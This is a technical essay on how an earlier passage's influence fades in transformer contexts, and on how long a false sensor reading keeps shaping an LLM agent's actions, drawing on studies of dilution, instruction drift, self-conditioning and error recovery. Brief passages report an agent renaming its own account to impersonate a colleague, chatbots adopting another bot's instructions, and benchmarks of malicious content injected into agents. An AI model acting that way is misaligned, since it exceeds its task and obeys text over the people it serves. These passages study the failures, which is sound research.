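Tests of accuracy by position place a fact at different points in a context of fixed length, but in an agent's log, an old passage stays in place while new tokens are added after it. Each new token receives some of the attention, so the passage's share shrinks. This is called dilution. The passage fades slowly. In small trained models, a hundredfold increase in distance cuts its effect on the hidden states to roughly 6% of its former size. A model can often still find a passage that has faded.

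### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a model's hidden states depend on its prompt. Xiang put the same human-written passage after two different prompts, so any later difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts. Without the shared passage, the prompts would normally lead to different texts, and the hidden states could differ because of those texts. A similar test would be to give a model two copies of the pumping station's log, one with "valve 3 closed" near the top and one with "valve 3 open", and compare the hidden states thousands of tokens later.

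If *h<sub>l</sub>*(*t*) and *h′<sub>l</sub>*(*t*) are the residual streams of the two runs after layer *l*, at the *t*-th token of the shared passage, the size of the difference is

$$\delta_l(t)=\lVert h'_l(t)-h_l(t)\rVert\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times t^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets how fast the difference fades. With α = 1, the difference halves whenever the distance doubles. A prompt's share under uniform attention shrinks at this rate once the context is much longer than the prompt. With α = 0.6, the difference falls by only about a third with each doubling.

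Xiang used 100 prompt pairs of each of four kinds: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. The shared passages came from Wikipedia. The table shows α before and after training, averaged over the four kinds.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.66 |
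| Pythia-1b | 0.73 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.33 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (trained only) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first two layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and mostly 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. Training makes the prompt's influence fade faster in these models.

A bigger change has a bigger effect at the start, but the effect fades at about the same rate. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 when one word differed and 0.70 when the prompts had nothing in common. The effect of paraphrasing faded a little more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

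The text that follows a passage can affect how fast the passage fades, but only in trained models. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the Wikipedia passages, the exponents of untrained Pythia-160m moved by at most 0.01, while α for one-word changes in the last layer of trained Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers recent content to attend to instead of the prompt, but did not test this. A log of loosely connected sensor readings may be closer to the shuffled text, in which case an old reading would fade more slowly than the exponents for unshuffled text would indicate.

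For the main figures, Xiang also averaged the differences over eight passages before measuring their size, so differences that pointed in different directions partly cancelled. Without that cancellation, α in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67, so the effect in a single run lasts longer than the main figures imply.

In the trained Qwen models, the fading slowed between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, as α dropped to 0.23–0.57 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and to 0.38–0.53 in most layers of the larger model. Xiang ruled out three causes: statistical bias, attention sinks that differ between the two prompts, and the structure of the Wikipedia passages. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt swung about 30% above and below the 1/*t* law, which probably explains the slowdown there. The measurements stop at 2,048 tokens, so it is unknown whether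 the fading speeds up again in the deeper layers.

### Dilution in a single layer

Why a passage fades at all follows from the softmax function. Suppose a query sees *n* keys with logits *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>*, and let Δ be the logit spread, the gap between the largest and the smallest. Every term in the softmax denominator is at least as large as the smallest one, so

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}\le\frac{e^{s_j}}{n\,e^{s_{\min}}}\le\frac{e^{\Delta}}{n}$$

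A prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* others therefore gets at most *Pe*<sup>Δ</sup>/(*P* + *t*) of the attention, which is Xiang's dilution lemma. The spread Δ has a limit because normalisation fixes the length of the vectors that go into queries and keys, and the weight matrices can stretch them only by a limited amount. ALiBi is an exception because its distance penalty has no limit, but that penalty makes old tokens fade faster.

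*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proved an earlier version, in which every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* if the logits stay within fixed limits. Measurements in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) agree well with this. As the context grew, attention to a token one, two or three places back fell roughly as 1/(*a* + *c*(*n* − 1)), a formula that explained 91% to 94% of the variation with *a* and *c* fitted to the data.

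Under uniform attention the spread is zero, and a passage's share of the attention equals its share of the tokens. If each step adds 300 tokens, a 30-token valve reading at the start of the log gets 30/330, or 9%, of the attention after one step, 1% after ten and 0.1% after a hundred.

But the share depends on the length of the whole context, not on how far back the reading is. A reading that arrives at step 50, after 15,000 other tokens, gets 0.2% of uniform attention one step later and 0.07% after a hundred steps. That is a threefold drop, compared with a ninetyfold drop for the early reading. A late reading therefore starts out weaker but fades much more slowly. Xiang's prompts were all at the start of the context, so the measured exponents may not apply to readings that arrive in the middle of a run.

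### From one layer to many

Relay through later tokens complicates this picture. Xiang's proof follows the difference between the two runs upwards through the layers. At the *i*-th token after the prompt, the difference after layer *l* has three possible sources: the difference already present at that position, the differences at the other shared tokens it attends to, and the prompt itself. By the dilution lemma, no shared token can get more than *e*<sup>Δ</sup>/*i* of the attention within the shared passage, and the prompt can get at most *Pe*<sup>Δ</sup>/*i*. In the same order, the three sources give the three terms of a recursion:

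$$\delta_l(i)\;\le\;c_1\,\delta_{l-1}(i)\;+\;c_2\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i)\;+\;c_3\,P/i$$

The bar marks the average over the first *i* shared tokens. The constants *c* depend on the model's weights and the range of its logits, but not on *P* or *i*.

Before the first layer, the shared tokens are identical in both runs, so δ<sub>0</sub> is zero and only the last term remains. After layer 1, the difference is at most of order *P*/*i*. Layer 2 averages these differences over the shared tokens so far. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i* is about ln *i*, the result is of order *P* ln *i*/*i*. Each further layer can contribute one more logarithm. For a model with *L* layers, the theorem states that

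$$\delta_L(t)\le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where *C<sub>L</sub>* does not depend on the prompt's length or the distance. For large *t*, this is of order *P*(ln *t*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*t*. The proof needs one assumption about the data, that the vectors never come close to zero just before normalisation, which Xiang confirmed on the measured texts but could not prove in general. A corollary carries the result over to the output. For any shared text, the total variation between the two next-token distributions is at most a constant times the same expression. In a real run the two texts would soon diverge, and the corollary does not cover what they carry forward.

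In *Sessa*, Horbatko (2026) earlier derived a bound of the same shape for the first tokens of a context. Horbatko bounded derivatives, which describe very small changes, while Xiang's theorem also covers replacing one prompt with a completely different one.

The logarithms are real and not a by-product of the proof. Xiang solved a simplified model exactly, in which all attention is uniform and layer *l* passes on differences with a fixed strength *g<sub>l</sub>*. After two layers,

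$$\delta_2(i)\approx\frac{P}{P+i}\left(g_1+g_2+g_1g_2\ln\frac{P+i}{P}\right)$$

The last term is relay. A fit to untrained Pythia-1b gives 0.66 for both strengths. With these values, relay supplies 44% of the difference made by a 30-token reading at the start of the log after one step, and 70% after a hundred steps. Over that span, the total difference falls about 50-fold, while the direct part falls 91-fold. Fading is even slower with more layers, so α decreases with depth in untrained models.

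### Why the theorem doesn't constrain trained models

In untrained Pythia-160m, the median logit spread was about 2, so *e*<sup>Δ</sup> is less than 10. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in the first three layers, which makes *e*<sup>Δ</sup> larger than ten million. In the deep layers it was at least 69, the largest spread the computer's number format could record. With a factor of ten million, the dilution lemma's upper bound on the valve reading's share is 10,000 after a hundred steps, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only after *Pe*<sup>Δ</sup> tokens, which for a 30-token reading is 300 million tokens, or a million steps.

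Even without the constant, the bound falls slowly. For the 12 layers of Pythia-160m, the expression (*L* + ln *t*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*t* shrinks only about eightfold as *t* grows from 300 to 30,000 tokens.

The theorem shows that if the text is held fixed, the prompt's influence must eventually vanish, decaying as 1/*t* with logarithmic corrections when *t* is large. Xiang says the theorem does not predict the exponents of trained models. No theory yet explains the measured exponents, which lie between 0.55 and 0.7.

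If we take these results at face value, with α = 0.6, the difference between "closed" and "open" after a hundred steps would still be 6% of what it was after one. The distance would have to grow by a factor of 100<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or about 2,150, for the difference to fall a hundredfold, which means going from 300 tokens to about 650,000. Under uniform attention in a single layer, the same fall would take about 110 steps. The 650,000-token figure is a long extrapolation from 2,048 tokens and from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but it suggests that letting the context grow is a poor way to get rid of a false reading.

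### How training speeds up forgetting

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many points in training, so Xiang could look for when forgetting sped up. In Pythia-160m, the exponents stayed near their untrained values for the first 128 training steps. By step 512, after about a billion tokens, α in the last layer had risen from 0.41 to 0.68, and it changed little after that. As α rose, attention stopped being nearly uniform.

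Xiang split what attention adds to the difference into a direct part, read from the prompt, and a relayed part, read from later tokens. In the untrained model, the relayed part supplied 73% to 97% of the late difference from the second layer on, and it hardly faded in the deepest layers. By training step 512, it had begun to lose information with distance, with exponents of about 0.4 to 0.5. Training seems to speed up forgetting mainly by weakening the relayed part. In the fully trained model, the two parts point in partly opposite directions and cancel, so it is hard to tell from their separate exponents how fast the total fades.

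Attention sinks cannot have started the process in this model, because the first token still received at most 0.3% of attention at step 1,000, well after the change.

### Prompts and instructions that wear off

Hidden states can differ without visibly changing the output. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured the output directly in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then fed each poem back to the model after a request to rate it. The wording of the request changed the probability of each poem token by 0.034 on average. In the fitted curve, the change shrank from 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth.

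Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential decay toward a constant floor, not a power law. A floor would mean that part of the effect never goes away, which matters for an agent. In eight of twelve pairs of prompts, the estimated floor was more than half of the average change. In two of the five models tested, the effect of switching from writing to rating stayed clearly larger than the effect of merely rewording the request. But a hundred tokens are too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline.

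Users notice the same fading when a chatbot stops following its instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At every round, they asked a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction. Llama-2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The Llama model also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never been given.

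Xiang's explanation, dilution, only partly fits the attention data. In one head of Llama-2-7B, attention to the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the other speaker's turn. Uniform dilution would lower it steadily with every token, whoever wrote it. The new content of the other speaker's messages seems to matter more than their length. The data also show only that attention and obedience fell together, not that one caused the other.

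Newer models drift as well. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Robinette and colleagues found that compliance falls as the conversation gets longer in several architectures. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on long coding sessions recorded from other agents. Some drifted substantially from their usual assistant persona, and restating the instruction restored it. Compaction did not reliably restore it, even though it makes the context much shorter, which suggests that dilution is not the only cause. Compaction may fall short because the summary passes on the style of the session it replaces.

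### Attempts to cancel dilution

If the prompt fades because its share of attention shrinks, a growing boost to its attention logits should stop the fading. Xiang added *s* ln(*n*/*P*) to the attention logits of prompt tokens, where *n* is the current length of the context. With *s* = 1, this exactly offsets dilution under uniform attention. In the untrained model, α fell to 0.10 or less in every layer. The table shows the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, along with a control that boosted an equally long stretch just after the prompt instead.

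| Strength *s* | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these networks. The case is strong for untrained models, but in a trained model, a boost that grows with length would also offset a learned preference for recent tokens, so the experiment can't distinguish that preference from dilution. Tuning the boost for each head made the prompt's influence grow with distance but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

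A boost can make a model follow instructions for longer. When Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, 31% of the texts were entirely in French without the boost and 94% with *s* = 0.5. The larger Qwen model did equally well with a constant boost of the same average size, so extra attention helped whether the boost was constant or varied. The boost also increased the share of texts in which the larger model began writing about the instruction itself, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

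Li and colleagues tried a different correction for instruction drift, called split-softmax. It raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1, so that with a power of 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Split-softmax kept Llama-2-chat-70B closer to its instructions, as did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Both methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and stronger corrections lowered it more. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better late in it.

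Other methods sharpen attention to whatever matches best, without singling out the prompt. To get half of a head's attention, a token needs a logit 8.0 higher than those of 3,000 equally matched others, or 10.3 higher than those of 30,000. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) therefore multiplies all logits by a factor proportional to ln *n*, so that the gaps grow with the context. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can set weights to exactly zero. In one common version, a token whose logit is at least 2 higher than all the others gets all the attention, however many others there are.

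Researchers do not agree on how strong the sharpening should be. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, list proposals ranging from the square root of ln *n* to the square of ln *n*. They show that the right amount depends on how many competitors have logits close to the highest one. Too little sharpening leaves these competitors mixed together, and too much puts nearly all attention on very few tokens. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need different amounts. The shape of the correction seems to matter for finding a fact in a long text. In the hybrid model of *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a factor that grew with ln *n* worked better than a constant one, unlike in Xiang's test with instructions. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) combines sharpening with a shortlist of documents,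 which limits how many tokens compete.

These methods affect safety differently. Boosting the system prompt helps an agent remember its instructions and, if anything, reduces attention to a false reading. General sharpening preserves any old passage that matches the current query, including a false reading such as "valve 3 closed".

### Faded but still findable

The Wikipedia passages in Xiang's experiments never required information from the prompt. The experiments therefore show how much a prompt affects unrelated text, but an agent may also need an old reading to answer a new question.

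In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested that second case. Each context contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 96% to 99% of the questions correctly when 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence surrounded the statement. Xiang's exponents for the base version of the same model, 0.55 to 0.63 in the deeper layers, would imply that the statement's passive effect had faded to a small fraction over that length. The model could still find the statement because it was the only text that matched the question.

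Filling the context with statements of the same form, which gave other secret codes, did far more damage, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of at most 2,048 tokens, the five models tested answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time without such a statement and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of the context's length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not intervene on attention, so this result is only a correlation. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and one lost some accuracy even with neutral filler.

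A few later reports that valve 3 is open could weaken an earlier false reading of its position more than thousands of tokens about pressure and temperature would, because the reports compete with it. If no later report mentions valve 3, the rest of the log is closer to neutral filler. The false reading may then have almost no effect for a hundred steps and still determine the agent's action at the one step that depends on the valve's position.

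## How long a corrupted observation keeps affecting an agent

The rates at which an old passage's influence declines hold for a fixed text, but an agent writes much of its own context. After reading "valve 3 closed", it may copy the claim into its notes, base a plan on it or start a pump. Each of these adds new text that reflects the false reading to the end of the context. Persistence, the number of steps for which the false reading still changes the agent's actions, can therefore be much longer than the time the original 30 tokens stay in the context. It also depends on factors such as how often the agent repeats its beliefs and whether it can undo its actions, which have little to do with attention.

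### How repetition keeps a false reading alive

Suppose the program around the agent keeps only the last 14 steps of the log. If the agent never mentioned the false reading, it would be gone after 14 steps. But suppose the agent restates the false reading with probability 0.2 at every step where it can still see the original or a copy. Each restatement restarts the 14-step count, so the false reading disappears only after 14 steps in a row without a restatement.

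For any one copy, the chance of this is 0.8<sup>14</sup>, or 4.4%. On average there are therefore 1/0.044, or about 23 copies, counting the original. A copy lasts 4.8 steps on average before the agent restates it or it drops out of the window. With *p* for the probability of a restatement and *w* for the number of steps kept, the average survival time is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^w}{p}\times\frac{1}{(1-p)^w}=\frac{(1-p)^{-w}-1}{p}$$

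which is about 109 steps in this example. Half of all such readings survive for more than about 78 steps, and one in ten for more than about 230. The table shows the average for other values.

| Chance of restating per step | 7 steps kept | 14 steps kept | 28 steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 21 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 34 | 181 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 109 | 2,580 |
| 0.4 | 87 | 3,190 | 4 million |

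The claim's survival time grows exponentially with the length of the window. At a restatement probability of 0.2, doubling the window from 14 to 28 steps makes the claim last 24 times as long. With a 14-step window, halving the restatement probability from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the average survival time from 109 steps to 34.

These probabilities are illustrative, and a real agent would not restate a claim at a constant rate. It would probably mention the valve several times while working on that part of the station, then not for a long while. A correct report from a second sensor could also end the repetitions. But compaction can make a claim last longer, because a summary is meant to keep what seems important. If each new summary keeps the claim with probability 0.95, the claim is lost at the 20th summary on average, which could be thousands of steps later.

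A certificate cannot rely on these averages, because in the worst case the agent restates the claim at least every 14 steps and the claim never leaves the context.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent that acts on false information may also fill its context with mistakes, and models tend to make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning and studies it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total.

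Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, even without reasoning before they answered. But the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them. The models stayed almost perfect for many turns when they only looked up values or only added two numbers. They made mistakes when they had to keep a running total while looking up values, which resembles an agent keeping track of which valves are open.

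To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of a longer context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and controlled what fraction were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake could not lower the score just by being carried forward.

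With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start because the context was longer. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

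Using thinking mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task and not just to continue the text. Another is that the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which left less for the model to imitate. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers.

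Other kinds of extra reasoning worked less well. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still made more mistakes after a history with errors. Telling models to check their previous total first helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the longer answers filled up its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the check and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

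Accuracy improved significantly when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3 12B's context, and shorter windows let the model keep going for longer. This works in their task because the latest total already sums up everything before it. But the pumping station's agent may need a fact from much earlier, such as which valve a technician removed, and a short window would delete it.

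The benefit of thinking may not extend to corrupted observations either. In this experiment, the word list and the words were always correct, so a model that ignored its earlier answers still had reliable data. A false sensor reading makes the data wrong, so an agent that reasons afresh from the log at each step will keep concluding that valve 3 is closed, unless the log also contains evidence against it.

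Self-conditioning also affects how to estimate the risk of a long run. If each turn independently had a 1% chance of failure, half of all runs would still have no mistakes after 69 turns. This calculation works for the first mistake, but the second may follow much sooner than 69 turns later. An error rate measured in clean runs is therefore too low for an agent that has already made a mistake.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of those on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes in such tasks is subjective,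 so the estimates are rough.

### Changes that never reach the text

Some changes to the context have no lasting effect. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny amount of random noise to a prompt's vectors and compared the outputs of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from slightly different starting points. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause any differences.

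In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the difference between the runs' hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, the difference was enough to change which of two tokens the model chose. After that, each run's predictions depended on a different text, and the runs quickly diverged.

Jaca and colleagues then limited attention to the last *w* tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the noise could not spread. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost immediately because the model attended mostly to perturbed tokens. With long windows, they diverged later but consistently. With windows of intermediate length, they never diverged during the test. The two runs generated enough identical tokens to fill the window before the noise could change which token was chosen, so the model could no longer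 attend to the perturbed prompt and the noise had no further effect.

This must be true when generation is deterministic, because once the noise can no longer reach the output, directly or by relay, both runs compute the same function of the same tokens. For an agent, the observations must also match. If one run sends a slightly different command to the station, the next sensor readings may differ, and the runs can then diverge even if their notes are identical.

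A false reading is unlikely to go unnoticed in this way. Replacing "open" with "closed" changes the input far more than the noise did, and an agent often comments on a reading in the same step. A short window would help most with readings that don't matter when they arrive. Jaca and colleagues tested windows mainly on this small model, but they report similar behaviour in a second one.

The experiment also shows why it is hard to measure persistence by comparing two runs. If noise that carries no information can eventually change the whole text, a different text after a corrupted observation doesn't prove that the agent still believes the observation. Comparing outcomes over many tasks is better.

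### One wrong observation in a long task

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested an agent based on Qwen3-14B on household tasks in ALFWorld. They first let the agent attempt each task undisturbed. A quarter of the way through a second run, they changed what the agent saw at one step without changing the simulated house. The agent saw either an observation from one or two actions earlier or a message that the observation was unavailable.

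The table shows how often the agent succeeded on 75 tasks that were not used to develop the method. In the last column, a small statistical model determined whether and when the agent had to look around again, which Xiao and colleagues call a refresh.

| What the agent saw at one step | No refresh | Selective refresh |
|---|---|---|
| The correct observation | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| The observation from one action earlier | 68.0% | 69.3% |
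| The observation from two actions earlier | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| A message that the observation was unavailable | 72.0% | 73.3% |

Without a refresh, a single observation that was two actions out of date reduced the number of completed tasks from 61 to 45. A message that the observation was unavailable reduced it only to 54, probably because the agent then knew it was missing information and could look again, which an outdated observation gave it no reason to do. A pumping station might therefore do better to mark a doubtful reading as unavailable than to pass on the last known value.

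To find out how long a correction stays useful, Xiao and colleagues added the refresh immediately or after one, two or four more actions. They compared two runs from the same starting point, one with the refresh and one without. In 93 tasks that the agent had completed undisturbed, an immediate refresh raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points after a two-step stale observation, but lowered it by 6.5 points after a correct one. The gap between the two effects was 14.0 points for an immediate refresh and 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points after one, two and four actions. So there is no sign that a correction becomes less useful within four actions, but the estimates are very uncertain. For the immediate refresh, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 to 25 points, and in a separate set of 100 tasks, which included some that the agent had failed undisturbed, the gap was only 4 points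 and could have been due to chance.

An extra look at the room can make an agent fail, even after a correct observation. The agent had already completed all 93 tasks, so in those cases the outcome could only change from success to failure. The failures also fit the sensitivity that Jaca and colleagues describe, since even accurate information changes the text and can lead the agent to act differently. Part of the damage from stale observations may have the same cause. Among 106 tasks, including some that the agent had failed undisturbed, an extra look after a stale observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures.

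Another test suggests that something other than the false belief often kept the agent from succeeding. Four actions after a two-step stale observation, a normal refresh raised success by 13.4 percentage points on a set of 67 tasks. A refresh whose result was hidden from the agent raised it by 10.4 points, and asking the agent to make a new plan raised it by only 1.5. The normal refresh rescued ten tasks, and the hidden one rescued eight of the same ten, so the agent didn't need the new observation in those eight. Perhaps it had already seen correct observations but was stuck in a bad course of action, and the interruption got it out.

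Selective refreshing recovered 9.3 of the 21.3 points lost when observations were two steps stale. The agent was small by current standards, and a stronger model might detect sooner that an observation doesn't fit its last action.

### How often agents recover, and how quickly

Agents also make errors when nobody has tampered with their observations, and studies of these errors cover more models and longer runs. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents working on desktop and web tasks, such as typing a departure airport into the browser's address bar. Two language models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked them all. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%), meaning that they removed the error or found a way around it without help.

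| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

The low figure for GPT-5 is weak evidence about the model, because GPT-5 worked on different tasks with different software. The two Claude models are easier to compare. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, the newer Claude model recovered from 64.4% and the older one from 43.8%.

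Agents that recovered took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. They typically noticed an error after about one step, but the time they then took to fix it varied more.

These medians exclude errors that the agent never fixed. If we count those as lasting longer than any fixed error, the median for all desktop errors rises from two steps to about the 91st percentile of recovery times for fixed errors. Web tasks have no such median, because two thirds of the errors lasted until the end of the run. An error will therefore probably either disappear within a few steps or last for the rest of the run.

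One unfixed error was often enough to make an agent fail the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed all their errors, 18.0% of those in which they fixed only some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap, because harder tasks make errors harder to fix and success less likely.

Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from later ones. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. If the corrected mistake in the context serves as a useful example, this effect is the opposite of self-conditioning. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, which would produce the same pattern even if the agents learned nothing.

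Recovery is probably harder after a false sensor reading than after most of these errors. If an agent types into the wrong field, the mistake is visible in the next screenshot. If a sensor falsely reports that valve 3 is closed, the agent may see nothing wrong until it starts the pump, and it then still has to work out that the reading was false.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude, a language model, to trace 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents back to the first error that led to each failure. Most of the systems were answering research questions. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice of first error was within one step of it in 59% of those. Where the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, such as the plan in which the wrong assumption first appeared.

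In those 88 runs, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later. The mean lag was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126. When the first error was a misread or ignored observation, the median lag was 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for made-up facts and 6 for bad decisions. Only ten runs had a misread or ignored observation as their first error, so this difference may be due to chance.

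The lags also depend on how long the runs were. Wang and colleagues define the visible failure as the wrong final answer or the end of the run, so no measured lag could exceed the length of the run. The median lag was 18 steps in the long runs of the Magentic-One system and 5 in the short runs of the CaptainAgent system. The median lag was 67% of the run's length. These figures are therefore safer to treat as lower limits on persistence, since many of the errors might have lasted longer if the runs had continued.

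In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained information that contradicted the error before the failure, and the agent could have used it to correct itself. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. Some agents did change course after a problem, but none of these responses fully removed the false belief or other fault behind it. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. This doesn't mean that such corrections never work, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and runs in which a correction worked are more likely to have succeeded.

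According to the same annotations, returning the agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. For the pumping station, restoring an earlier context therefore helps only if that context does not contain the false reading and the sensor has stopped sending it.

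Studies disagree about whether it matters when an agent encounters malicious content. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that such content succeeded more often when it came early in a run, and also when it came late within a single tool result. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found it highly effective both early and late in a task.

### When the effect is in the world

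Even if an agent completely forgets a false reading, the results of acting on it can remain. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent instead renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Clearing the agent's context might have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name. The 95 failures they annotated contain little evidence about such effects, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

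A controller without memory shows how this differs from persistence in the model. Suppose it reads the water level in a tank and, at each step, corrects a tenth of the difference from the target. The level is on target, but one reading is 10 cm too high, so the controller lowers the water by 1 cm. The next reading is accurate and shows the water 1 cm too low, so the controller starts to raise it. The difference shrinks by 10% per step, and about a tenth of it still remains after 22 steps. Each later action is the right response to an accurate reading, but both the readings and the actions differ from what they would have been without the false reading.

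A transformer that controls a machine from a window of recent sensor readings would add another source of persistence, because a false reading remains in its input until it leaves the window. If the window also contains the transformer's past actions, the ones that the false reading caused remain for longer. A short window limits these effects, but not the effect of the deviation in water level that the false reading caused. In a system that amplifies small deviations faster than the controller corrects them, that deviation would grow instead of fading.

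Agents that work on computers could in principle undo their mistakes, but they rarely do so without being told. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Recovery*, using successful runs that gave the same result on every replay. They drove the agent off course, let it continue, and checked whether it returned to the earlier state. To count as a return, the screen had to match, and replaying the remaining actions of the successful run from there had to complete the task. The second condition catches changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered configuration file.

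The strongest open model in the test, EvoCUA-32B, restored the earlier state in fewer than 1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had only limited success. When Bang and colleagues explicitly asked the models to return to a particular earlier state, the recovery rate rose by 17.9 percentage points on average. General-purpose models improved more than models with extra training on computer tasks, perhaps because that training covered only how to move forward.

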